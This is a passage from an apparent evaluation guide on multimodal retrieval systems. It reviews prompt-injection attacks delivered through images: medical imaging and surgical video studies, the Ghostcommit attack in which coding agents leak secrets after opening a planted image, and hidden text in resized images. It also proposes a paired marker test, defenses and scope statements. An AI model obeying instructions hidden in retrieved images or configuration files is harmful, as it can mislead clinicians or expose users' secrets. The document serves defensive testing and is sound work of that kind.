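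Images make the habit harder to learn. Training rewards a model for reading printed words in pictures, and many systems attach the picture to the user's own message, so the words appear where real requests do. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found visible text influences these models disproportionately compared with the rest of the scene. The misleading signs in the location test described earlier had this effect even though they contained no instructions.

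Whether a text filter can inspect an instruction in an image also depends on how the image reaches the generator. If the water company runs OCR on a scanned letter, any instruction in the letter becomes text that a filter can inspect before the generator receives it. Uploaded photographs and tool screenshots arrive as pixels, which a text filter doesn't read. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison discusses a finding by the browser company Brave that screenshots can carry instructions to AI browsers without the user noticing.

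### Two medical studies

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, ran one of the first peer-reviewed tests. They took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six types of imaging, and asked four models from 2024 to describe them. In the attacked runs, an added instruction was meant to make the model leave out the tumor. The instruction was in the text of the request, in the image, or in another image shown just before. The researchers repeated every run three times, and a physician scored the answers. There were 594 attacks in total.

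| Model | Tumors missed, no instruction | Tumors missed, with instruction | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The last column is the difference between the other two, so it leaves out tumors that the model would have missed anyway. For Claude 3 Opus, the published figure is two points below the difference between the published miss rates. Under the definition used for planted images, GPT-4o's attack success rate would be 89%. Neither figure gives the share of correct findings lost to the attack. GPT-4o found 78% of the tumors without the instruction and 11% with it, so it lost about 86% of its correct findings. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 48%.

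Instructions in text and in images were both harmful in almost every setting, though less so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is weak evidence about retrieved text, because the text instructions were part of the user's own message, so a model that followed them was doing what its user appeared to want. The scoring rule also suits medicine better than security. An answer in which the model reported no abnormality but admitted to ignoring one as instructed counted as harmless, because the admission would warn a doctor, but in a test of whether models obey such instructions, that answer would be a success for the attacker.

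The 594 attacks came from only 18 patients, so they aren't 594 independent trials. Average rates ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue slides, but with three patients per image type, only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant. All four models are now far out of date, so their rates can't predict how a current model would do.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested somewhat newer models on 100 surgical video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting a needle or a polyp. They delivered the attacks as text or as an overlay in the video. Accuracy was as follows:

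| Model | No attack | Text attack | Overlay throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Both kinds of attack did great damage. The overlay did more damage to two models and the text did more to the other two, by at most five points, so these results give no reason to think that images are generally more dangerous than text. Duration made a much larger difference. An overlay near the start of the clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only to 0.71, while one that lasted throughout lowered it to 0.50.

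One part of the study tested overlaid text that made a false statement but gave no command. On ten clips that showed bleeding, an overlay claiming that there was none lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.42. On ten clips without bleeding, the opposite claim lowered it from 0.70 to 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust, with accuracy falling from 1.00 to 0.77 on the clips with bleeding and from 0.90 to 0.67 on those without. Accepting a false label and following an instruction can produce the same wrong answer, so an accuracy score can't show which one happened.

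Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the color, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. The attack degraded these assessments too, so the researchers conclude that it disrupts perception instead of merely overriding the final decision. That may be right, but a model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what it perceived. The models in *Mirage* described images that nobody had given them, and a model that has accepted the overlay could write assessments to match. Asking for the assessments had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack, which rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen2.5-VL and fell from 50% to 37% for o4-mini-high.

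### Images in code repositories

The medical attacks changed an answer, while an attack called Ghostcommit made coding agents leak secrets. The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated it in July 2026. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the attack requires a contributor to add an image to a software project, along with a configuration file that leads the agent to trust the image. The human reviewer must read the code but skip the image. The agent must later open the image during a routine task and have permission to read the project's secrets and write them into the code.

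The result depended more on the tool around the model than on the model. The same Claude Sonnet model leaked the secrets in two coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in a third, Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code refused with every model tested. These tools control which files the model receives, which of those files count as trusted conventions, and what the model may do. A robustness score for the model alone therefore can't replace a test of the whole product.

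Malwarebytes gives no success rates or number of trials, so the size of the difference between tools is unknown. The demonstration also doesn't isolate the image's effect, because a text file had told the agent to rely on the image. *GitInject* (2026), which studies agents in automated software pipelines, finds that such configuration files are dangerous on their own. An outsider can add one to a proposed change, and the agent loads it as an authoritative instruction before processing the change itself. *GitInject* also argues that simulated tools can't adequately test these pipelines, because the outcome depends on details of the real setup that a simulation doesn't reproduce.

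DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, has made a stronger claim about images. It announced an attack called InkJect and listed GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker access. DeepKeep's technology chief says the company manipulated models that would refuse the same kind of attack in text. That would be an important result, but DeepKeep reports only that success varied across models. It gives no attack rates or trial counts and mentions no matched text runs. The claim is a good reason to run a paired test, but it provides little basis for estimating the result.

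### What developers report about newer models

For at least some products, recent success rates for prompt injection are much lower than those in the medical studies. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that gives the model's test results, Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use improved more than anything else in its tests of agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

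Zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, by the calculation used earlier for zero out of 35. That bound applies only to scenarios like the ones Anthropic tested, and the water company's uploads may not resemble them.

A score also means little without the number of attempts behind it. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

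$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Some attacks evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them, but a single-attempt score still badly understates what a persistent attacker can do. The same article reports rates of up to 92% for rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

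Results also vary with the agent's environment. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The two environments differ in their tasks and in what the agent may do, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of images, even though an agent that works a graphical interface usually relies on screenshots. According to VentureBeat, the card divides its results by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. To measure the effect of images, an evaluator needs separate results for the same instructions given as images and as text, which a breakdown by surface doesn't supply.

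Cards can change after publication. OpenAI revised the health-related scores in its GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September 2026 because an evaluation had been misconfigured. A company that cites a card should therefore record the date of the version it used.

### A paired test with a harmless marker

To compare text and images directly, the water company can deliver one harmless instruction in both forms and see whether the system acts on it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) uses this kind of comparison and defines the difference as

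$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{image}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{text}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. (The paper calls Δ the modality gap, a term that elsewhere in this report means the separation between image and text vectors.) A negative value means that text attacks work better. In that study, however, the user's message itself asks the model to do what the image says, so the test measures whether a model will carry out harmful requests in image form. The water company has a different worry, which is that the system will obey an image when the user asked for something else.

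For its own version, the company takes 200 ordinary questions and prepares one retrieved item for each in four forms: a text passage, the same text with the marker instruction added, an image of the passage, and an image of the passage with the marker instruction. The text and image forms therefore have the same content. The marker instruction is to call a dummy tool that only writes a log entry, and none of the questions gives the system a reason to call it.

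A tool call is easier to score than a code word in the answer, because a system may quote the code word while warning the user about a strange instruction, and a simple search would count that as following the instruction. If the system has no tools, the company can use a code word but should have a person read every answer that contains it.

The question, the prompt, the permissions and the item's position among the retrieved material stay the same in all four runs. The marker goes in the retrieved item, never in the user's message. The company should run the test on a copy of the real system with dummy accounts, for the reason *GitInject* gives.

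The test also has to save the exact pixels that the model receives, after any resizing or compression. Gigarefurb's *Hackers can hide AI prompt injection attacks in resized images* reports a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that processing during upload can reveal text that people can't see in the original. Shrinking an image can also make a visible instruction unreadable. In a separate run, the evaluator asks the same model to transcribe each saved image, to avoid counting an instruction the model couldn't read as one it resisted.

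With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Retrieved item | Questions | Dummy tool called |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passage | 200 | 0 |
| Passage with marker | 200 | 14 |
| Clean image | 200 | 1 |
| Image with marker | 200 | 36 |

The success rate is 7% for text and 18% for images, so Δ is 11 percentage points. The clean runs show that the system almost never calls the tool unprompted. If the model could transcribe the marker in only 180 of the 200 images, and all 36 calls came from those, the success rate among readable images would be 20%.

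Because each question appears in both forms, the uncertainty depends on the questions where the two results differ. Suppose the system acted on both forms for 10 questions, only on the image for 26 (b), and only on the text for 4 (c). With n = 200, the 95% interval is approximately

$$\Delta \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n} = 0.11 \pm 0.05$$

The true difference is probably between 6 and 16 points, so a text-only test would clearly understate this system's exposure. If b and c had been 9 and 8, the company would have no evidence that images were worse. A new model or a change in image processing would still be a reason to repeat the test.

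A marker measures whether the system follows instructions in an image, not whether it would do harm. According to Malwarebytes, Sonnet refused in Claude Code because leaking secrets was inappropriate, so it might have followed a harmless instruction from the same image. A model could also ignore a pointless request to write a log entry but follow a more persuasive one. The marker rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate of real attacks. A specialist team can test harmful goals separately, with fake secrets and repeated attempts.

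The comparison gives each item directly to the generator. The company should then add some marked images to a test collection and run the complete system. It should also send other marked images through the upload and screenshot routes, which the retriever doesn't control.

### Comparing defenses

A system can check images for instructions by running OCR on each one and passing the text to a filter. This can extend an existing text filter to images, but the filter can inspect only what the OCR engine recovers. DeepKeep says that its attack got past OCR-based scanners while the models could still read the instructions. Scanning also takes computing time and produces false alarms, because forms, manuals and safety notices contain many legitimate commands. The filter could block a notice that staff need, such as one telling them to close a valve before inspection.

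**Treating retrieved content as data.** The operator labels retrieved items as evidence and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. This is easy to do, but the label is itself only input, and the model may not follow it. Clusmann and colleagues tried a related measure, reminding the model to act ethically. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reminder reduced the share of attacked runs with no reported tumor from 64.8% to 27.8%. It didn't help the other three models, and neither did a second copy of the model acting as a supervisor.

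A stricter design has a separate model without tools read each chart and return only a month and a number. An instruction in the image then has almost no way to reach the model that acts, although the returned month may still be false. This design adds a model call for every image and can't handle open-ended questions. Any version of the defense also needs exceptions for documents the system is supposed to follow, such as a coding agent's configuration files. Ghostcommit exploited that kind of trust.

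**Limiting tool permissions** is the most dependable of the four defenses against serious damage because it doesn't rely on recognizing the attack. An agent that can't read the company's passwords can't leak them, whatever instructions an image contains. But limiting permissions doesn't prevent wrong answers, and it makes the system less useful. For example, an assistant that can search reports but can't send email can't forward a report to a customer. A question-answering system like the water company's loses little by having read-only access, so that should be the default.

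CyberMaterial (2025), writing about the Trail of Bits finding, recommends explicit user confirmation for sensitive actions. Confirmation works only if the user sees what will really happen. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that approval boxes in some coding assistants named a harmless file while the edit went to a sensitive one. At 300 requests a day and ten seconds each, the company's employees would also spend 50 minutes a day clicking, and many would soon stop reading the requests. It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo.

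Published results for combined safeguards vary widely. Anthropic reports that its improved browser safeguards cut attack success against Claude Opus 4.5 by more than four fifths, from 8.0% to 1.4%, in tests where the attacker adapted over 100 attempts per environment. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and tests differ, so the water company can't use either figure to predict what its own safeguards will achieve.

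The company can repeat the paired test with each defense switched on, including the clean runs. Suppose the scanner reduces tool calls on marked images from 36 to 12 but also blocks 9 of the 200 clean images. Whether the scanner is worth using depends on what those 9 images were and on what the system could do if it obeyed an instruction in an image. When the defense is a limit on permissions, the log should record attempted and completed calls separately. If the company withdraws access to the tool, completed calls fall to zero, but the model may still attempt 36, and those attempts could succeed if someone restores access.

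## Stating what the evaluation covers and what it leaves out

Few teams will run every test described so far. A company short of time may test its system with text questions and text sources and write "text only" in its report. This can mean that the system refuses images, that it accepts images but nobody tested them, or that it turns images into text and the tests began with that text.

### Three claims behind "text only"

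If the system doesn't accept images, the text results cover everything the generator can read, and an instruction hidden in a photograph can't reach the generator. Users will still ask about figures, so the report has to describe what happens when they do. *FATHOMS-RAG* reports that its text-only pipeline discarded figures and that the models often made up answers about them.

A refusal also needs to be tested by sending an image through each route. The variety of test files matters more than their number, because a software rule either covers a file type or doesn't. For example, 200 rejected photographs are weak evidence that the system would reject a chart embedded in a spreadsheet.

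If an evaluation tests only text on a system that also accepts images, its results remain valid for text, but readers can't use them to infer how well the system reads charts or whether it obeys instructions in pictures.

Results from a system that converts images to text are the easiest to misread. Suppose OCR turns "41%" in a scanned letter into "47%", and the evaluator writes both the question and the reference answer from the transcript. The system answers "47%" and the test marks it correct. This test measures how well the system uses its transcripts. If the evaluator takes the reference answer from the original scan, the test also catches conversion errors, and the evaluator can report that it covers scanned letters. Likewise, an attack test that starts from the transcript shows how the generator handles an instruction already converted to text, but not how the OCR engine or captioning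 model handles a manipulated image.

All three meanings can apply to one system. According to the water company's original inventory, the system dropped charts from PDFs, ran OCR on scanned letters and passed uploaded photographs to the generator as pixels. The company therefore has to state what it accepted and tested for each route.

### How far untested images limit an accuracy claim

Suppose the company has since changed its system so that charts reach the generator, but has tested only text. The system answers 90% of text questions correctly, and 12% of the 200 logged questions in the earlier sample needed a figure. If s is the share of questions that need images, a_T the accuracy on text questions and a_I the unknown accuracy on image questions, overall accuracy is

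$$A = (1-s)\,a_T + s\,a_I$$

The unknown a_I must lie between 0 and 1, which gives

$$(1-s)\,a_T \;\le\; A \;\le\; (1-s)\,a_T + s$$

With s = 0.12 and a_T = 0.90, the lower bound is 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792 and the upper bound is 0.792 + 0.12 = 0.912. The difference between the bounds always equals s, the share of untested questions.

Both inputs are estimates. The 95% interval for the share was 8.2% to 17.2%, and if the text score comes from 400 questions, its margin is about three points. Taking the least favorable values on each side widens the range to about 72% to 94%. The system would therefore meet a company's requirement of 70% accuracy and miss one of 95% however it performs on images, but the company would have to test images to know whether it meets 85%.

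The calculation depends on the company measuring the 0.90 with image retrieval switched on, as in daily use. Retrieved images can displace useful passages or contradict them, so a text score measured without images may not hold for the 88% of questions that need only text.

The bounds also count a refusal to answer and a false answer as the same failure. Suppose the system answers 6% of text questions wrongly and abstains on 4%. The share of wrong answers across all questions then lies between 0.88 × 0.06 = 5.3% and 17.3%. For employees who act on the answers, this range may matter more than the range for all failures.

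A small image test narrows the range considerably. The company already has the 24 figure questions from its log. If the system answers half of them correctly, the estimate of overall accuracy is 0.792 + 0.06 = 0.852. The margin of 20 points on the figure questions affects only 12% of the total, so it adds 2.4 points of uncertainty. The 400 text questions add about 2.6. For estimating overall accuracy, then, 24 figure questions are enough to bring the uncertainty about images down to the level of the uncertainty about text. (Measuring accuracy on figures alone still takes the 96.)

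### Why a security claim has no such bounds

It is tempting to apply the same formula to attacks. If attacks through text succeed 2% of the time and images make up 12% of the traffic, the formula gives an overall success rate between 1.8% and 13.8%. Neither number means anything, because the formula assumes that attacks arrive by each route in fixed proportions. Employees ask about charts when they need a chart, but an attacker chooses whichever route works. Against an attacker who knows which route is weaker, the relevant attack success rate (ASR) is at least

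$$\max(\text{ASR}_{\text{text}},\, \text{ASR}_{\text{image}})$$

Because the image rate is unknown, this could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. A text test can show that a system is vulnerable, but passing one doesn't establish that the system is safe.

The 12% doesn't limit the damage either, since an image-borne instruction can also take effect during unrelated questions. One uploaded photograph may be enough.

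Even the 2% applies only to attackers like those in the test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes preliminary work in which the company PRISM Eval automatically refined harmful text prompts against a target model, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Ordinary safety scores are also a poor substitute for an attack test. MLCommons, the industry association behind AILuminate, reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in its ordinary safety test.

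A text-only report can support one security claim about images, namely that they can't reach the generator. The company would have to show this for every route, and for the captions and descriptions that accompany images, since those enter as text.

### What a scope statement contains

A scope statement is the part of a report that says which inputs, system and threats the results cover. For the water company, it might contain the following:

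| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input types accepted and tested | Text questions and passages: accepted and tested. Uploaded photographs, charts from PDFs, browser screenshots: accepted, not tested. |
| Treatment at ingestion | Charts: pixels kept, with a model-written description for search. Scanned letters: OCR, checked against the scans. |
| Share of real questions that need images | 24 of 200 logged questions (12%; interval 8.2% to 17.2%) |
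| Attacker access assumed | Can add text files to the collection, can't add images or edit captions |
| Versions | Generator, retriever, captioning model, OCR engine and prompt, each with a date |
| Reason for each exclusion | Charts and photographs: no judge calibrated on images. Screenshots: browsing tool still on trial. |
| What would reopen the question | A new generator or captioning model, a new permission, or 35 or more figure questions in the next sample of 200 |

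The line on attacker access deserves the most suspicion. The company's test assumes that an attacker can add only text, but the company accepts photographs from customers, so an attacker could add images too. Writing the assumption next to the list of accepted inputs makes this mismatch visible.

A report should state which versions were tested, because small changes can invalidate a result. Under the rules that Ghosh and colleagues set out, anyone who advertises an AILuminate grade must keep the model's weights, system prompt and safety features as they were in the test. If the system prompt changes, the publisher must present the system as untested. Publishers must also give the benchmark's version and label results from retired versions as obsolete. For a multimodal system, the same rule should cover the captioning model and the image-resizing settings, because either can change what the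 generator receives.

How much an exclusion should worry readers depends on the reason for it. If the system doesn't accept screenshots, leaving them out of the evaluation doesn't matter until the system changes. If screenshots are rare, leaving them out can change overall accuracy only slightly, but they may still pose a security risk. If no reliable scorer exists for them, the risk is unknown and may be large. Many reports give no reason, so readers can't tell which of these applies.

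The last line of the table should list events that someone will notice. The threshold of 35 is just above the upper end of the interval for the current sample, which is 17.2% of 200, or about 34 questions. A higher count would suggest that employees now ask about figures more often, perhaps because they have learned that the system can read them.

The statement should also list threats that the evaluation did not test. This report focuses on wrong answers and unwanted actions, but image collections can also leak information. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that determine whether a particular image is in a private collection or recover its caption. A company that stores customers' photographs should say whether it tested for these attacks.

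#### Rewriting a vague limitation

Suppose the company's draft report contains this sentence:

> The evaluation focused primarily on text, and multimodal content remains a direction for future work.

A reader can't tell whether the system accepts images, how many questions need them, or when the future work will happen. A usable version is longer:

> In September 2026, the company tested version 3.2 of the assistant on 400 text questions, and the assistant answered 90% correctly. The assistant also accepts uploaded photographs, charts from PDFs and browser screenshots, but the company did not test these. About 12% of logged questions need an image, so accuracy over all questions is between 79% and 91%, not counting sampling error. The company did not test attacks through images, so these results don't show whether the assistant resists them. It left images out because it had not yet calibrated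 its automatic judge on charts. It will test images before the assistant can send messages, and by March 2027 at the latest.

A manager whose staff only look up procedures can now decide that the assistant is good enough, while an engineer who works mainly with charts can see that nobody has tested it for that work.

Placement also matters, because if the 90% appears in a summary and the rest on page 30, most readers will take the 90% as the accuracy of the whole system. Ghosh and colleagues suggest asking whether a reasonable person relying on the benchmark would believe that it covers something it doesn't.

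### How published evaluations state their scope

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a good model for reporting mixed results. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 difficult academic questions, about 14% of which require an image. Two of the models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could answer only the text questions. The main results mark both with an asterisk, and an appendix gives every model's score on the text-only questions. Some of the scores, in percent:

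| Model | Text-only questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 | – |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4 | – |

These models are long out of date, but readers can still apply the bounds to their reported scores. Even if o3-mini had missed every image question, it would have scored 0.86 × 13.4 = 11.5% on the whole exam, well ahead of o1's 8.0%. DeepSeek-R1's lower bound is 7.3%, which is below o1's score, so its lead on the text questions doesn't show which model would do better on the full exam.

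The text questions went through a harder filter, so the similarity between the two columns doesn't show that images make no difference. Phan and colleagues accepted questions that leading models failed, and they screened the text questions against two more models than the image questions. They also told reviewers to turn images into text where possible, because this often helps models answer. The 14% is therefore partly an editorial choice, and the water company couldn't use it in place of its own 12%.

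The average also hides large differences between subjects. The published engineering scores are consistent with 111 questions, 62 of them without images, so about 44% seem to need an image. By the same reasoning, the share in chemistry is about 39%. A text-only score covers most of the exam but little more than half of the engineering part. The water company's engineers and customer service staff may also differ in how often their questions need an image, and if so, the company should report the share for each group.

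#### HELM and VHELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, is a large text benchmark that clearly reports what it leaves out. It pairs 16 core scenarios, such as question answering and summarization, with seven measures, such as accuracy and robustness. It covers 98 of the 112 possible combinations, and a grid shows which ones are missing. A separate chapter lists gaps in the scenarios, measures, targeted evaluations, models and ways of prompting them.

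Disclosing an evaluation's gaps doesn't fill them. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) credits HELM with systematically describing what it omits, but argues that HELM still doesn't give a robust picture of the models' capabilities or risks. For example, HELM has only one dataset for sentiment analysis.

*VHELM* (2024) extended the framework to models that take images and text as input and produce text. It tested 22 models on 21 existing datasets and sorted the results into nine aspects. In a footnote, it excludes models that produce images.

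The name of an aspect can suggest more than its tests cover. *VHELM* defines robustness as giving the right answer despite harmless changes to the input text, such as typos. It also includes some image tests, including sketches and unusual pictures, but the models handled typos better than these images. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o ranked first for knowledge, reasoning and visual perception but scored 81.5% on the sketches and unusual pictures, behind Gemini 1.5 Flash at 88.6%. A reader who saw only that a model was "robust" could assume that it copes with blurred scans.

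To test safety, *VHELM* used one dataset, in which some images contain harmful instructions, and a classifier that checks the output for toxic language. The share of toxic outputs was close to zero for every model. But a polite, step-by-step plan for selling a fake medicine contains no toxic language, so it could pass this check. *VHELM* describes its safety coverage as thin and warns that other attacks on such models have succeeded. The near-zero rates are therefore weak evidence that the models resist instructions in images.

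#### AILuminate

AILuminate tests whether chatbots resist requests for dangerous or illegal help. Ghosh and colleagues specify that it covers only single, text-only exchanges with general-purpose chatbots in US English. Many chatbots also accept images, but the benchmark's grade doesn't cover how they respond to them.

The developers also ran a pilot with images. Each test paired an image with a question, and only the combination was dangerous, such as a photograph of a bleach bottle with "Should I drink this?" Testing the text and the image separately would miss the danger. Commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, and open systems up to 14%. Some open systems appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the request. With a better vision model, those systems could give more unsafe answers, so a low rate of unsafe answers isn't enough to support a safety claim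 about images.

A later draft benchmark for resistance to attacks covers two input types, text alone and text with an image, and MLCommons measures a separate baseline for each. Its stated limits include testing only in English, using only single exchanges, covering few vision-language models, and relying on an evaluator whose error rate is too high for high-stakes decisions. A buyer can compare these limits with their intended use.

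An AILuminate appendix lists ways a benchmark can mislead, along with possible remedies. One remedy is to state prominently that the benchmark covers little of the possible input, which AILuminate had not done, according to the appendix.

#### Security surveys

Research on RAG security often doesn't state that it covers only text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines poisoning as adding malicious text to a knowledge base, though it mentions elsewhere that systems can index images directly or convert them with OCR. An evaluator who built a test from the definition alone would leave out false images without deciding to.

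Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 studies and propose a card that every security evaluation should report. It covers:

- where in the system the attacker or the defense acts
- whether the goal is to change answers, block them or extract private data
- whether the attacker knows the target questions in advance
- the attacker's knowledge, access and budget
- the configuration of the system under attack, and other assumptions
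- whether the attacker adapts to the defense
- the effect on usefulness and speed
- the statistical uncertainty

This would fix many of the problems in the attack studies discussed earlier, where success rates depended on access and on the number of planted items. Xu and colleagues warn that rates measured under different conditions can't be ranked. But the card has no separate field for input type. An evaluator could record it under the system's configuration, but could also complete the card for a text-only test without mentioning images. The water company should add a line stating which input types the system accepts and which were tested.

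The card also wouldn't prompt anyone to describe the other items in the collection, such as the generic background photographs that limit how far the *Vis-Poison* success rates apply.

#### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires parts of such a statement in some cases. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document the modality and format of a model's inputs and outputs under Annex XI. This entry shows which inputs a model accepts, but it needn't show which of them anyone tested. For high-risk systems, whose duties start later, Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, along with known circumstances that could affect them. An untested input type looks like such a circumstance. A tool that answers questions about annual reports probably wouldn't count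 as high-risk, so the water company would be writing its scope statement by choice.

### When a text-only core is enough

Cost is the most common argument for testing only text. HELM's first round of tests cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours. VHELM limited each scenario to 1,000 examples to save time and money, and still processed 915,000 images. It also turned many questions into multiple choice so that software could score them. A company with one system and a few hundred questions pays much less for computing, and its main expense is people's time. Writing about 130 figure questions and keeping 96 of them takes a few days. The several hundred human labels needed to calibrate a judge on images are a better reason to wait.

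Readers' attention is also limited. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that HELM contains hundreds of evaluations but that much smaller leaderboards summarize them because of limits on cost and attention. A short text core is easier to understand and repeat, but readers tend to overlook whatever it leaves out, so a short core needs a scope statement more than a long core does.

A stronger argument for keeping a fixed set of text questions is that the company can compare this year's system with last year's, even if it has replaced the captioning model in between. Figure questions are less stable because a new captioning model can add to the text an answer that was previously only in the image. Text questions also allow fair comparisons between models that take images and models that don't, as in *Humanity's Last Exam*.

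The difficulty of scoring is the strongest argument for leaving images out of the evaluation, at least for long answers. In the AILuminate image pilot, none of the automatic evaluators accurately reproduced the human safety judgments. Automatic evaluators have probably improved since, but an uncalibrated one can produce a precise score that is wrong by an unknown amount. Without calibration, it is better to report that images are untested. But software can check short factual answers whatever their source, so the difficulty of judging citations is no reason to leave out the figure questions.

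A text core is enough for choosing between two text retrievers, or for evaluating a system that verifiably refuses images and tells users so. It is also enough when the accuracy bounds already settle the decision and no outsider can add images. It is not enough when any group of users depends on figures, even if that group asks only a small share of the questions.

It is also inadequate when strangers can supply images to a system that can act on what it reads. The water company is close to this, because it accepts customers' photographs and plans to let the assistant send messages. It could publish the text results now, add the 24 figure questions it already has, and run the paired test with a harmless marker before it grants the new permission. That test needs no image judge, because a log records whether the system called the dummy tool.
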